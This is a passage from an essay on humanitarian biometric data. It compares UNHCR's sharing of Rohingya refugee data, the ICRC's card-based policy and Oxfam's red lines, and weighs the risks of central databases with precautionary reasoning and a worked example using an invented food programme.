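UNHCR also had a serious reason for sharing the data. Most Rohingya have no documents to prove that they come from Myanmar, which denies them citizenship, and many hope to go home when it is safe. Official confirmation that they lived there could help them. But UNHCR itself considered return unsafe, so it could have waited to share each refugee's data until that person asked to go back. That would have kept most of the benefit while exposing far fewer people.

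### The Red Cross keeps the fingerprint on a card

The ICRC adopted its *Policy on the Processing of Biometric Data* (ICRC, 2019) in August 2019, after the Yemen dispute had begun but before Human Rights Watch published its report. The policy approved seven uses of biometrics. The ICRC may, for example, use DNA to identify the dead, compare photographs to trace missing people, and put inked fingerprints on emergency travel documents. It may also give aid recipients a card that contains their biometrics, provided that they keep the card and the ICRC keeps no database.

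Each design keeps some of the benefits and gives up others.

| | Card without biometrics | Biometrics on the person's card | Central database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can staff check that the right person is collecting aid? | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agency find people who registered twice? | Only from names and other details | Only from names and other details | Yes |
| Can it recognise someone who has lost the card? | Only from other records | Only from other records | Yes |
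| Could one theft or seizure expose everyone's biometrics? | No | No | Yes |

The ICRC will not make biometrics a condition of aid. If someone objects to their use, staff must provide the service without them. Staff must also carry out an impact assessment before a new biometric project, unless an earlier assessment covers it, and consider whether the ICRC could resist the authorities' demands for the data.

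The ICRC's policy combines fixed limits with a weighing of risks and benefits. It forbids some options outright, such as storing biometrics in a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can erase, or using a kind of biometric that the recipients find unacceptable. But the ICRC may give biometrics to a government for a humanitarian purpose if several conditions hold, including that the risks do not outweigh the expected benefits.

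The ban on a database is also less permanent than the others. The ICRC's leadership can approve new uses and must review the policy at least every three years. People who worked on the policy wrote in a 2023 article for the AI Now Institute that it rules out central databases "in the short term", so better technology could lead the ICRC to lift the ban.

In November 2021 hackers broke into the ICRC's systems and compromised the personal data of over 500,000 people. The attack became public in January 2022. Tsui and colleagues note that the databases contained no biometrics, so the attack is evidence that even a careful organisation can lose its data, but not that biometrics have leaked. It also shows how little is protected by storing biometrics on a card instead of in a database, since the hackers got data about half a million people without any fingerprints. A list of Rohingya names and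 villages would likewise have been useful to Myanmar even without thumbprints.

### Oxfam's pause and its later policy

Oxfam stopped using biometrics in 2015 to give itself time to study the risks. The study it commissioned found that it was practically impossible to judge whether biometrics were necessary and proportionate, because nobody had measured how much fraud there was.

Oxfam could have kept the pause until better evidence appeared, but its partners and donors were already using biometrics. James Eaton-Lee, Oxfam's head of information security, told a 2020 panel that a moratorium is hard to maintain "when you don't know what safe looks like", Biometric Update reported. A pause also leaves staff without instructions for working with a partner that has already taken refugees' fingerprints.

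In 2021 Oxfam replaced the pause with a policy that allows biometrics within "red lines". Staff must have a defined purpose and a plan for storing the data. They must also give people a real choice and get their consent, or have a clear justification where consent isn't possible. They may not store biometrics at field level, and should leave the data under people's control when they can. Oxfam GB (2025) still lists the policy among its rules.

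Oxfam's red lines leave more to judgment than the ICRC's ban on a biometric database for aid. This lets Oxfam work with more partners, but field staff under pressure have to decide what counts as a real choice about registering for someone who needs food.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argued in *Risk, Precaution and Science* (2007) that multiplying probability by harm makes sense only when there are good grounds for both numbers. People may know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. They may disagree about which outcomes are harmful, or fail to imagine an outcome at all. In these cases, a single figure hides what they don't know. For Stirling, precaution means comparing more alternatives, listening to more people and giving weight to whether a decision can be reversed, which doesn't automatically lead to a ban.

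The invented food programme shows the difficulty. Its biometric system brings a net gain of $700,000 a year if 5% of claims are duplicates. Suppose that a hostile government could use the database to find and attack refugees, and that an analyst puts the harm at $1 billion. The break-even probability is:

700,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.07% a year

The analyst would have to know whether the chance of the government getting the file is above or below about 1 in 1,400, and has no good way to find out. In 2021, the Taliban took over biometric databases that US forces left behind in Afghanistan. An official who approved those databases years earlier would have struggled to estimate the chance of that happening.

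The harm would also be hard to undo. Refugees can change a phone number but not their fingerprints, and deleting the original file doesn't remove copies that others hold. The ICRC points out that the people it helps may not want to be identifiable forever.

Critics of precaution often object that refusing a system can also cause severe and irreversible harm. A child who goes hungry because an agency has refused the only system its donors will fund may never fully recover. This objection is strong when the agency cannot deliver aid without biometrics, but much weaker when it can, as is often the case with cards. Using cards may mean losing some food to duplicate claims, but collecting biometrics creates a database that nobody can reliably take back. An agency that starts with cards can still build a database later.

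### People who cannot say no

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken strictly, that right would forbid driving, so Hansson allows exposing someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A benefit to others, however large, is not enough. Driving is acceptable because nearly everyone gains from a system that allows it, even though drivers endanger one another.

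Registration for aid could meet this condition, because refugees get food, and fewer duplicate claims may leave more of it for them. Sending their names to Myanmar is much harder to justify. A refugee who did not want to return gained nothing and faced a serious risk, while the governments and agencies involved faced almost none.

The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that 300 to 400 families, many of whom had lived in the Bangladeshi camps since the early 1990s, had lost food aid and other services after refusing to give fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR argued that biometrics prevent fraud, make distribution efficient and keep donors' confidence while funding is short. It said the families could still get health care, but a refugee from one camp said clinics had turned people away. Privacy International, a campaign group, said consent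 isn't freely given when refusing could mean losing life-saving services.

UNHCR had some reason to insist, since a search for duplicates works only if nearly everyone takes part, and anyone claiming twice would opt out if allowed. But if each family had five members, the families came to at most 2,000 people among about a million refugees. Even if all of them had been claiming double rations, the loss would have been 0.2% of the food. UNHCR could have checked such a small group in other ways, particularly people it had known for 30 years.

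A rule that lets anyone refuse registration could also encourage many more people to do so. The agency could respond by reviewing the rule if more than a set share, such as 2%, opted out, instead of cutting off aid to the first families who object.

### The cost of refusing a database

An organisation that stops searching for duplicates collects less data but also feeds fewer people. In the invented programme, 5,000 of the 100,000 rations go to duplicate claims, and with a fixed budget those rations would otherwise feed 5,000 more people. Names, family details and local knowledge might catch some of the duplicates, but probably not all.

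An organisation that refuses can also lose its funding. People interviewed by Tsui and colleagues said that WFP had in several cases required organisations to use its register in order to receive money. A small charity that refused might have to close a programme, and the people it served would lose more from the closure than they gained in privacy.

If another organisation has to leave an area and people would otherwise lose aid, the ICRC may temporarily take over that organisation's biometric system, even if ICRC policy would normally ban it. The ICRC then has six months to complete an impact assessment and propose how to bring the system into line with the policy.

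The ICRC can also rely on cards issued by other agencies instead of taking more biometrics. Another agency may already have searched for duplicates, so the ICRC loses less by its refusal than it would if every agency refused. WFP and UNHCR register people on a far larger scale and could not rely on others in the same way.

Biometric Update reported in 2024 that researchers working with the ICRC were looking for a way to find duplicate registrations without storing everyone's biometrics in one place. If such a method works at scale, it would remove most of the reason for a central database, just as synthetic data removed the reason for restricted access in the health agency's choice.

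### New uses for the Rohingya register

The Rohingya data have meanwhile acquired new uses. Bangladesh's Election Commission wanted the register to keep refugees off the voter roll, and complained in August 2025 that UNHCR had still not given it access despite an agreement in March, according to bdnews24's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025). UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* announced that the agency would open the data in 2026, through a new government database, to the commission and other authorities, including the foreign and home ministries, the passport department and the telecoms regulator.

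UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists the benefits, such as legal SIM cards for refugees and more reliable identity records. UNHCR says the Bangladeshi government has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar. It warns refugees that refusing to let it process their data "may lead to deregistration" and the loss of protection and aid. The Rohingya therefore have less choice about these uses than UNHCR said they had in 2018 about sharing data with Myanmar.

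Mistakes in the register now matter more, and not only to refugees. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes a link between the register and the national identity database, which automatically compares fingerprints. People who gave their fingerprints to get relief can now find it harder to prove their citizenship. The newspaper found that the register included at least 420 of the roughly 500 Bangladeshi families living around two of the camps.

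In August 2026 Myanmar said that it had confirmed 308,797 Rohingya in Bangladesh as former residents, up from about 42,000 in 2021, and that returns would begin only when security improved, according to Dunya News' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026). This recognition is useful to refugees who want to go home, but those who fear a forced return still depend on the Bangladeshi government's promise for protection. UNHCR registers refugees jointly with that government, so it could hardly pass the ICRC's test of being able to resist the authorities' demands for data.
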